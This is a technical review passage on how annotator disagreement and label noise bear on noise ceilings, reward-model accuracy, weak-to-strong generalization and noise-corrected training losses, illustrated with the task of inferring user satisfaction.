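Random errors in the test labels limit the score that any model can achieve. Inoshita (2026) makes this argument carefully for emotion in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. Suppose 60% of annotators would label a comment "annoyance" and 40% "disappointment". A model that has to choose one label should choose annoyance, but it will still differ from a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable mismatch rate over a dataset gives the lowest error rate that any model could achieve from the same text.

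That average is hard to estimate when only about three people have labelled each comment. For GoEmotions, with its emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 depending on the statistical method. A widely available classifier had an error rate of 0.39, which is at the limit by the highest estimate and well short of it by the lowest. Only the conclusion that at least 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable passed all of Inoshita's checks.

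Inoshita also looked at irony, the task closest to sarcasm. Before correction for careless annotation, irony had a higher unavoidable error than offensiveness or emotion. After the correction, the cautious estimates for irony and offensiveness were almost identical, at about 0.14, so much of the disagreement about irony was probably noise rather than real ambiguity.

A second argument is that a suspiciously good score may come from learning a dataset's quirks. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) used 343 web pages that several annotators had labelled for controversy. To simulate a human classifier, Foley drew one annotator's label for each page as the prediction and another as the truth, and repeated this 10,000 times. The measure was AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random controversial page above a random uncontroversial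 one. The simulated human had a median AUC of 0.852, and the best published classifier had already reached 0.856. Foley concluded that researchers should not believe any higher score on this dataset without more labels.

This suspicion is reasonable for a small test set that researchers have used repeatedly, but the limit depends on how one simulates the human. Foley's six simulations had median AUCs from 0.64 to 0.89, and the published classifier scored far above the lowest. All six also imitate a person, and a model could do better than that. If the average label counts as the truth, a model that predicts the average label for every page exactly has an AUC of 1, compared with 0.89 for Foley's simulated human.

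Models also tend to do worse where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five annotators compared model-written turns in a conversation with turns by professional scriptwriters. They rated content, style and reasonableness, not feelings, but their average kappa of 0.33 is typical of emotion labels too. The researchers then measured how often language model judges agreed with the annotators' most common answer. For a judge that gave yes-or-no answers, agreement was 0.76 when only two annotators had chosen that answer, 0.80 when three or four had, and 0.93 when all five had.

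A perfect judge would show a similar pattern. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and each annotator independently errs 20% of the time. When all five agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. When they split three to two, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so a perfect judge would be marked wrong on a fifth of those cases. Subasic and colleagues interpret disagreement as a measure of item difficulty, which may be right, but their figures would also fall if the items were equally easy for the judge and only the test labels became less accurate.

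### What a perfect model would score

The highest score that a perfect predictor could get when tested against imperfect labels is called the noise ceiling. For correlations, it follows from the attenuation formula that Spearman published in 1904. Take the model in which a rating is a signal plus an unrelated error, and suppose a predictor outputs the signal exactly. Its covariance with the rating is the variance of the signal, so

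$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{signal}, \text{rating}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{rating})}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Two raters with independent errors also have a covariance equal to the variance of the signal, but both of them have noisy ratings, so the denominator is the full variance of a rating:

$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{rating}_1, \text{rating}_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{rating})} = \text{reliability}$$

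A model that perfectly predicted what raters have in common would correlate with a rater more strongly than another rater would, because its predictions would not contain a rater's error. In Müller and colleagues' study of film recommendations, a single satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30. Two raters would therefore correlate at 0.30, while the perfect model would correlate with one rater at √0.30, or about 0.55.

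The ceiling rises when the test label is an average of several ratings. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the formulas give these correlations:

| Compared with the test label | One rating | Mean of 5 | Mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One further rater | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A perfect predictor | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Researchers have used both kinds of figure as an upper bound. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) averages the correlations between individual people and the group, as in the first row, and warns that models may exceed this average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes the two. In its data, where 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners, a single rater correlated with the consensus at about 0.6, but a perfect model could reach 0.99.

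Comparing a model's agreement with a panel to the agreement between two individuals can therefore be misleading. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) cautions that the comparison "is not symmetric", because a majority vote has less noise than one person's label. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model correlated at 0.72 with the average of 16 experts, although pairs of experts correlated at only 0.16. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of 16 such experts has a reliability of about 0.75 and a noise ceiling of about 0.87, which is still above the model's 0.72.

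*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) tested the square-root rule on real ratings, using a version that allows for some items being noisier than others. Nobody has a perfect predictor with which to test the ceiling directly, but if the rule is right, the square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent panels. Cumlin split the raters of four datasets in half, estimated the ceiling from one half, and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves. For ratings of emotional intensity in music, both numbers were 0.50. The largest gap was in a set of speech-quality ratings, where the squared ceiling was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

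The formula can also correct a measured score, as long as the model's errors are unrelated to the raters'. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the model tracks the signal. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe streets looked. A single rating had a reliability of 0.14, and with about seven ratings per image, the ceiling was 0.74. The correction raises the model's correlation from 0.26 to only 0.36, so most of the shortfall came from the model, even though the ratings were very noisy.

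Noise in the model lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained several copies of the same model and measured how closely their predictions agreed. To calculate the ceiling, it multiplied that figure by the reliability of the human ratings and took the square root of the result. If the correlation between copies of a reward model were 0.80, the ceiling against a single satisfaction rating would fall from 0.55 to √(0.30 × 0.80), or 0.49.

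### The same result for yes-or-no labels

Suppose that half of all users are frustrated and that each annotator independently mislabels a fraction e of the messages. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is 0.5, so their kappa is

$$\kappa_{\text{annotators}} = \frac{(1-e)^2 + e^2 - 0.5}{0.5} = (1-2e)^2$$

A model that is always right agrees with an annotator whenever the annotator is right, with probability 1 − e:

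$$\kappa_{\text{perfect model}} = \frac{(1-e) - 0.5}{0.5} = 1-2e$$

Two annotators who each mislabel 20% of messages agree with each other on 68% of them, with a kappa of 0.36. A perfect model agrees with each annotator on 80%, with a kappa of 0.60.

On these assumptions, Chowdhury and colleagues' ceiling of 0.724 is too low. A kappa of 0.724 between experts implies that each errs about 7.5% of the time. The majority of three such experts errs only 1.6% of the time, so a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.97 with it. The judge's kappa of 0.48 is half of that. If we start from the experts' kappa before their debate, 0.38, the ceiling is 0.81 and the judge reaches 60% of it. These figures are rough, particularly after the debate, when the experts' errors were no longer independent. But 50% and 60% are at least close, whereas treating agreement itself as the ceiling gave 67% after the debate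 and 127% before it.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had experts and 54 language models score whether answers were correct. The experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.801. Four models had slightly higher kappas with the experts, up to 0.813. The researchers called these models "super-consistent" and thought this might indicate either greater reliability or oversimplified judgement. If the square-root rule roughly holds for their three-level scores, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.9 with the experts, so 0.813 needs no special explanation.

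### Measured scores, the truth and difficult data

The claim that annotator agreement is a ceiling can mean that agreement limits a model's test score, that it limits how often the model is right, or that models tend to be worse where agreement is low. The evidence for each interpretation is different.

Test scores do have a limit, but it is usually higher than the agreement between two annotators, and it applies only to errors that a model cannot predict. Inoshita treats a score above the estimated limit as a sign that the estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the researcher may have calculated the score and the limit in different ways.

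Agreement does not limit how often a model is right. The perfect model in the yes-or-no example is right about every message but has a kappa of 0.60. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 published systems that scored above their annotators' agreement, and simulated models can do so too. Agreement does limit the annotators' accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. With many annotators who agree on 68% of messages, average accuracy is at most about 82%. If they share mistakes, it could be much lower, and even a perfect predictor of their shared signal would be wrong about users.

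A model may still be unable to do much better than its labels if they all come from one person. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked noun phrases and scored from 84 to 93 out of 100 against an expert reference. Systems trained on one person's labels did about as well as that person, whose score the paper calls an effective upper bound. A model can learn one person's habits because they are consistent, and these systems had no other annotator's labels to offset them.

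There is good evidence that low agreement and poor performance go together. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was 0.51. The correlation was higher both among systems whose performance exceeded their annotators' agreement (0.81) and among the rest (0.65), but sorting systems this way creates some correlation by itself. In the first group, a system with high agreement must by definition have even higher performance.

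It is less clear how much of the 0.51 reflects worse models, because noisy test labels lower every model's score, including a perfect one's. One annotator labelled more than 95% of Mozetič and colleagues' Spanish tweets and agreed poorly with their own labels when relabelling the same tweets (alpha of 0.24). The classifier's score fell as the researchers added more of these tweets, but they tested it on the same annotator's labels, so the fall could partly reflect noise in the test set. Measuring how much noisy training labels harm a model requires a test set with more reliable labels than the training set.

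### Reading a reward model's held-out accuracy

Developers often evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on examples held out of training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier work in which annotators comparing responses to general instructions agreed 73% of the time. If every comparison is equally difficult, 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, so a perfect reward model would have a held-out accuracy of about 84%.

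The ceiling is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the comparisons. Suppose annotators always agree on 46% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 54%. They agree 73% of the time overall, because random choices match half the time. Even a perfect model can only guess on the random ones, so in this extreme case its accuracy is also capped at 73%. An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%, and a developer needs several labels per comparison to narrow that range.

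This may also explain why Mozetič and colleagues' classifiers levelled off so close to the annotators' agreement. If most of the disagreement was about truly ambiguous tweets, the noise ceiling was not far above that agreement. But the classifiers were simple by current standards, and their own limits may have stopped them from improving before they reached the ceiling.

Reward models trained on inferred satisfaction have a further limit that annotator agreement does not measure, because annotators read the user's follow-up message, which the reward model does not receive. Suppose a technical answer pleases half the users who receive it and annoys the other half, and every annotator can tell from the follow-up which users were pleased. The annotators agree perfectly, but a reward model given only the request and the answer will predict the user's reaction correctly half the time.

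A reward model's held-out accuracy can also exceed the human noise ceiling when one language model has labelled both the training and test data. The labelling model's mistakes are partly predictable from the text, so the reward model can learn them. If the labelling model mistakes "thanks anyway" for satisfaction, the reward model will gain held-out accuracy by giving high scores to the unhelpful replies that usually get that answer.

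## The view that random errors average out, so a model can exceed its labels

If annotators make their mistakes on different messages, the wrong labels push training in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, so the model learns mainly from the correct labels, which are consistent. On this view, modest agreement between annotators means that developers need more labels, but it does not limit how often the finished model is right.

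### How the averaging works

Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 users nearly the same broken script, and all of them are dissatisfied. A different annotator judges each user's satisfaction from their follow-up message and independently errs 20% of the time, so about 800 labels are right and 200 are wrong. A reward model that cannot distinguish between the 1,000 replies minimises its loss by predicting a 20% chance of satisfaction for each. If it had to choose between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", it would choose "dissatisfied" every time and be right about every user.

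The Spearman–Brown formula describes several people rating the same item. Here each message was labelled only once, and the averaging takes place across similar messages, because the model gives them all the same prediction. Its most likely answer then amounts to a majority vote among everyone who labelled a similar message.

Reward models usually supply a score instead of a yes or no, and noise of this kind leaves the ranking of the scores intact. If a reply satisfies users with probability p, and annotators flip each label with probability e, the share of "satisfied" labels is

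$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With e at 0.2, replies that satisfy 90%, 50% and 10% of users get scores of 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26. The order is right, but the differences are 60% of their true size. A policy trained on these scores with a drift penalty of β behaves like one trained on the true scores with a penalty of β/0.6. A developer who knows e can compensate by lowering the penalty or correcting the loss.

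With more than two categories, a model can tolerate even more noise. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain deep networks approach the best possible classifier as data accumulate, without any correction for the noise. With K categories, this holds if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, so on a five-level satisfaction scale almost 80% could be wrong. The proof requires the errors to be spread evenly over the wrong categories, so that the right category is still the most common label even at just over 20%. Errors about satisfaction are unlikely to be that even, because an annotator who misses sarcasm tends to label a 1 as a 5.

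### What noisy labels cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many extra labels are needed for random errors to average out. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Each example has a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, where e is below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

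The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at a rate of e. A rule that is wrong about a share d of the items disagrees with the correct labels on those items and with the incorrect labels on all the others:

$$d(1-e) + (1-d)\,e = e + d\,(1-2e)$$

The gap between the two rules is therefore d(1 − 2e), instead of the d that perfect labels would give. At an error rate of 0.2, the gap is only 60% as large. Chance fluctuations in a measured disagreement rate shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so shrinking them to 60% takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². The learner need not know e in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate that any rule achieves is an estimate of it.

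When half of all users are frustrated, (1 − 2e)² is also the annotators' kappa, so the cost in labels is simply one divided by kappa:

| Error rate of each annotator | Two annotators agree on | Kappa | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.04 | 25 times |

Kappas for emotion and satisfaction typically range from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer would need five times as many labels at 0.2 and 1.7 times as many at 0.6. The extra labels are easy to collect if they come from conversations that users have anyway. If a fifth of the labels in Peng and colleagues' 186,000 examples were wrong at random, the examples would be worth about 67,000 perfect ones. But a single language model assigned those labels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

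Experiments with neural networks fit this arithmetic fairly well. If a dataset has nine random labels for every clean one, then by the formula it needs 100 times as many labels in total as a fully clean one, including ten times as many clean labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that the required number of clean labels rose slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels. With the same amount of data, training on clean labels always worked better.

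### Richie and colleagues' simulations

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, set up one of the simplest cases in which a model could outscore its annotators. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two simulated annotators answered "yes" with probability σ(x), so both nearly always answered "yes" to an item at 3 and were equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" at 0. They labelled the same 100 test items, and each also labelled a separate half of 1,000 training items. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the training labels, compared its answers with each annotator's on the test items, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

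The model's labels matched the annotators' labels more closely than the annotators' labels matched each other, with an average kappa of about 0.35 compared with 0.16. The model also had a higher F1 score, 0.67 compared with 0.58 for the annotators.

A perfect classifier, which answers "yes" whenever x is positive, would have an expected kappa of 0.35 with each annotator. The model had already reached that maximum with 1,000 noisy labels. The square-root rule would put the ceiling at 0.40 because it assumes that all items are equally hard, but here every annotator was about equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when x was near zero.

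The model still tended to score higher in runs where the annotators happened to agree more, with a correlation of 0.48. Richie and colleagues suspect that the idea of a ceiling has lasted because of this correlation, together with the long period when models were too crude to reach the annotators' level.

They then made the simulation more realistic in four ways, and ran each combination 400 times:

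- One annotator leaned towards "yes" and the other equally towards "no".
- The annotators became more consistent, which raised their kappa to levels common in published work.
- The annotators used a second variable that the model never received.
- The model itself answered with some randomness.

The model's average F1 score was higher than the annotators' in more than 80% of the 54 combinations, including when the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, leaned slightly in opposite directions and relied a little on the hidden variable. The model scored lower only when it lacked an input, and in all but one of those cases its answers were also partly random. In the exception, the annotators were highly consistent, did not lean either way and gave the hidden variable half the weight of the visible one.

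The annotators' opposite leanings increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The study is limited because its scores measure agreement with the annotators and don't directly measure truth. If both annotators had leaned towards "yes", the model would have learned the same leaning and still scored well.

The input missing from reward models is the user's follow-up message, which only the annotators see. It probably matters far more than the hidden variable did in the simulations, so a reward model could easily fall short of its annotators' agreement even if it had averaged out every random error.

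### Evidence from real systems

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 published systems, from six papers, that scored above their annotators' agreement. Their tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Richie and colleagues point out that treating agreement as a ceiling on model performance can waste money. They cite SimLex-999, a test of how well models estimate word similarity, whose makers paid for new annotations partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older tests.

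*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), a study of user satisfaction, points to the same conclusion. One language model played a customer with an assigned personality, such as disagreeable or anxious, while another helped the customer book a hotel or restaurant. Two other models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared pairs of these conversations and judged which assistant the customer would have found more satisfying. The researchers then gave 175 of the pairs to human annotators, two per pair, with the same question and criteria.

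The human annotators agreed with each other on 47.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.189. The judges agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.337.

Part of this difference comes from ties. The annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. If two annotators each independently call a tie 22% of the time, exactly one of them will call a tie on about 34% of pairs. If one annotator is replaced by a judge that never calls ties, that share falls to 22%.

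Even with ties excluded, judges agreed with annotators more than annotators agreed with each other (kappa of 0.525 versus 0.304), so ties do not explain the whole difference. By the square-root rule, a perfect predictor would score about 0.55 against these annotators, and the judges came close to that. But the remaining pairs were probably easier than average, since people are more likely to call a tie when two conversations are closely matched.

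The study shows that a model can predict observers' judgements of satisfaction better than another observer can. It does not show a model averaging out the errors in its own training data, because the judges were not trained on these annotators' labels. The study also had no real users whose satisfaction could settle who was right.

### Transcendence

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what it means for a model to exceed its labels. A model "transcends" the experts who produced its training data if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. "Expert" here means anyone who supplies data, however unskilled.

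Their first result is negative. Suppose a model has unlimited data and imitates it perfectly, and that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's answers then have the same distribution as those of an expert picked at random, so its expected reward is the experts' average:

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

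Plain imitation therefore cannot beat the best expert, but changing how the model chooses its answers can. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. At a temperature of 1 it picks outputs in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved that if always giving the most likely answer would beat the best expert, then sampling at any sufficiently low temperature would too.

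Suppose one annotator always recognises sarcasm but guesses at technical complaints, and another does the reverse. If half of the messages are sarcastic and half are technical, each annotator is right 75% of the time. A model that imitates both gives the right answer a probability of 75% on every message. At a temperature of 1, it is right as often as the annotators are. At a temperature near 0, it is always right, because it picks the most probable answer.

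A reward model does not sample its scores, so sampling temperature has no direct equivalent in it. Its score reflects the annotators' average opinion. Any gain over the annotators comes later, when the developer or the training algorithm acts on which reply scored highest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models on the moves of human games from Lichess, limiting each model to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

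The gains at low temperature came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea of a majority vote, in which weak players blunder at key moments but in different ways, so the best move is still the most common one.

The researchers attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the 1500 dataset varied least in their choice of move and those in the 1000 dataset varied most. In their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players at 1500 may generally miss certain ideas that players at 2000 see, and a vote among players who all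 miss the same idea will miss it too. Three datasets are weak evidence for this explanation, and stronger players would also vary less if they found the best move more often.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, controlled the experts' errors directly. Its simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts about a world of fictional people and places, and held a randomly chosen false belief about every other fact. A small language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. This worked because the false beliefs were scattered, so the true answer was usually the most common even though only a fifth of the experts knew it. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

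Abreu and colleagues call this "skill denoising", and they accept that it often fails in practice because people without expertise tend to share misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can outperform the people who produced its data. In "skill selection", experts write mostly about what they know, so the data on each topic come mainly from people who understand it. In "skill generalization", a model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. Annotation projects usually assign messages at random, which rules out skill selection. A developer could restore it by sending sarcastic messages to annotators who are good at recognising sarcasm, if there is a way to identify both those messages and those annotators.

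### Weak-to-strong generalization

Many developers now get their inferred-state labels from one language model, so they cannot rely on errors averaging out across many annotators. A strong model trained on a single weaker supervisor's labels may still outperform that supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the results. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

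$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

On 22 language tasks, including sentiment analysis, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. Students did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 70% with correct labels, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would reach 61%.

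This result is the closest to reward models, and it is the weakest. Random noise in the test comparisons does not explain the weakness, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same proportion. Where the gap between supervisor and student was largest, the student's accuracy on this task rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. An extra round of training on the responses without the preferences raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

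Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. They used science questions and simple classifiers that drew on one language model's internal features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and improved on it very little. When the researchers randomly flipped correct labels to match that supervisor's accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

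In an extreme test on the language tasks, every question included the supervisor's answer, so that the student could copy it. The share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had trained on few examples of small models' errors, whereas language models train on vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say. A strong reward model might therefore easily learn how readers typically misread a sarcastic message.

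### Which errors a student inherits

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024) later made the link between a student's disagreement with its supervisor and its improvement more precise. For numerical predictions, it proved that the student's true error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03 on the same measure, the student's true error is at most 0.07.

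Disagreement is only good news if the student is capable of representing the right answer. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied a student that learns by linear methods and split the supervisor's error e into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case, the student's gain is

$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\text{cannot represent}}\|^2 - A$$

where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student drops the part of the error it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on the direction of the larger error. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good a student it will produce.

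Whether an error is random thus depends on the model being trained as well as the annotators. If annotators habitually take "thanks" at face value, the resulting errors might act as random noise when training a model too simple to connect them with particular kinds of reply. A more capable model could learn the connection and reproduce the errors.

Other recent analyses reach compatible conclusions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which also deals with linear regression, finds that a student copies its teacher's error on concepts it has learned and filters out high-variance noise elsewhere. Anything the teacher is structurally unable to express limits the student, because the student matches the labels by discarding knowledge it could have used. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student is likelier to beat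 its teacher when it approximates an average over the teachers that could have produced it, which favours using several teachers. It also finds that more decisive predictions help, much as a low temperature did in chess.

A supervisor may also rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer, as "thanks" often accompanies satisfaction. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) calculates the error from such cues separately from the error due to label noise, and finds that whether the student improves depends partly on how similarly it and its supervisor represent the cue. Less similar pairs do better, so a developer who labels the data with one language model and uses a close relative as the reward model has chosen a less favourable pair.

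Removing the wrong labels can help a lot. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct, and kept only the answers that seemed most reliable as training labels. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on filtered labels and 81.2% on correct labels. The filter had to be trained on questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed. A developer who wanted a similar filter for satisfaction would first need conversations in which the user's actual state was known.

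### The condition that errors are not shared

All these gains depend on annotators not making the same mistakes on the same messages. Having mostly correct labels overall is not enough. Angluin and Laird show this with an example in which error rates differ between two kinds of item, and the example also applies to satisfaction, with slightly different numbers.

Suppose every user is dissatisfied. 90% of their messages are plain complaints, which annotators misread 5% of the time, and 10% are sarcastic praise, which annotators misread 60% of the time. The correct rule, that everyone is dissatisfied, fails to match 10.5% of the labels. A rule that counts sarcastic users as satisfied and everyone else as dissatisfied fails to match only 8.5%. A learner that minimises mismatches will therefore learn the second rule, and more labels will make this more certain.

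That learner is more accurate than its labels on average, since it is right about 90% of users and the annotators' labels are right about 89.5%. But it is wrong about every sarcastic user, while the annotators were right about 40% of them.

Labeling errors can distort a reward model's scores even when the majority label is always right. Suppose 30% of annotators misread sarcastic messages as satisfied, and 5% misread plain complaints that way. The majority would be right about every user, but a reward model trained on individual labels would give a score of 0.30 to replies that provoke sarcasm and 0.05 to those that provoke plain complaints, even though both had failed the user equally. For the ranking to be reliable, error rates must be similar for different kinds of reply, even if most annotators read each message correctly.

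A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether this condition holds. Li and Cai point out that adding the same error to every supervisor and subtracting it from the truth leaves all the labels unchanged. Disagreement between supervisors therefore reveals only how their errors differ, not the error they share. With five labelling models, the best weighting depends on at most four unknown quantities, which a developer can estimate from labels known to be correct. But no weighting removes an error that all five make and the student can represent. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the labels, and for satisfaction the closest available evidence is users' own reports.

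## Training methods that correct for label errors

Training can compensate for annotators' mistakes if the developer knows how often they misread satisfied users and how often they misread frustrated ones. Researchers call this noise-robust learning, which also includes methods that try to compensate without knowing the error rates.

A training method's assumptions about label errors determine which errors it can correct. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) sets out the three usual types of label noise. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true label, so annotators might mislabel 10% of satisfied users and 30% of frustrated ones, whatever those users wrote. Under non-uniform noise, the chance can differ from item to item, as when annotators understand plain complaints but take sarcasm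 at face value.

### Uniform errors

Uniform noise takes the least work to handle. A loss function ℓ is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant C. If s is the model's prediction, y the true answer and e the error rate, the expected loss on a noisy label is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(s,y) + e\,\ell(s,1-y) = (1-2e)\,\ell(s,y) + eC$$

The constant does not affect which model has the lowest loss, so as long as e is below one half, a developer can train on the noisy labels as if they were clean, without knowing e.

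Reward models normally use cross-entropy loss, which is not symmetric. The absolute error |y − s| is symmetric, but it suits reward models badly. The expected absolute error is lowest when the model predicts 1, both for a reply that satisfies 60% of users and for one that satisfies 90%, so the policy could no longer learn that the second reply is better.

### Errors that depend on the true answer

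Suppose 60% of users are satisfied. Annotators label 10% of these users frustrated, and they label 30% of the frustrated users satisfied. Call the first error rate μ and the second ν. The share of "satisfied" labels is then 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. A developer who knows both rates can run the calculation backwards:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{labelled share} - \nu}{1-\mu-\nu} = \frac{0.66-0.30}{0.60} = 0.60$$

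The same rates also fit in a transition matrix, which has a row for each true state and a column for each label:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0.60,\ 0.40)\,T = (0.66,\ 0.34)$$

Multiplying the labelled shares by the inverse of T recovers the true shares. The matrix form extends to any number of categories. On a five-level satisfaction scale, T has 25 entries, and the entry for a true 1 labelled as a 5 would account for much of the misread sarcasm.

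Natarajan and colleagues (2013) built this inversion into the loss, so that a model can learn from individual noisy labels. In the form that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives, with the symbols used here, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell(s,1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(s,1) - \mu\,\ell(s,0)}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell(s,0) = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell(s,0) - \nu\,\ell(s,1)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With the rates in the example, the corrected loss is 1.17ℓ(s,1) − 0.17ℓ(s,0) for a "satisfied" label and 1.5ℓ(s,0) − 0.5ℓ(s,1) for a "frustrated" label. The "frustrated" labels have larger weights because annotators mislabel 30% of frustrated users but only 10% of satisfied ones. Since a frustrated user gets the right label 70% of the time, the expected corrected loss for that user is exactly ℓ(s,0), the ordinary loss on a correct label.

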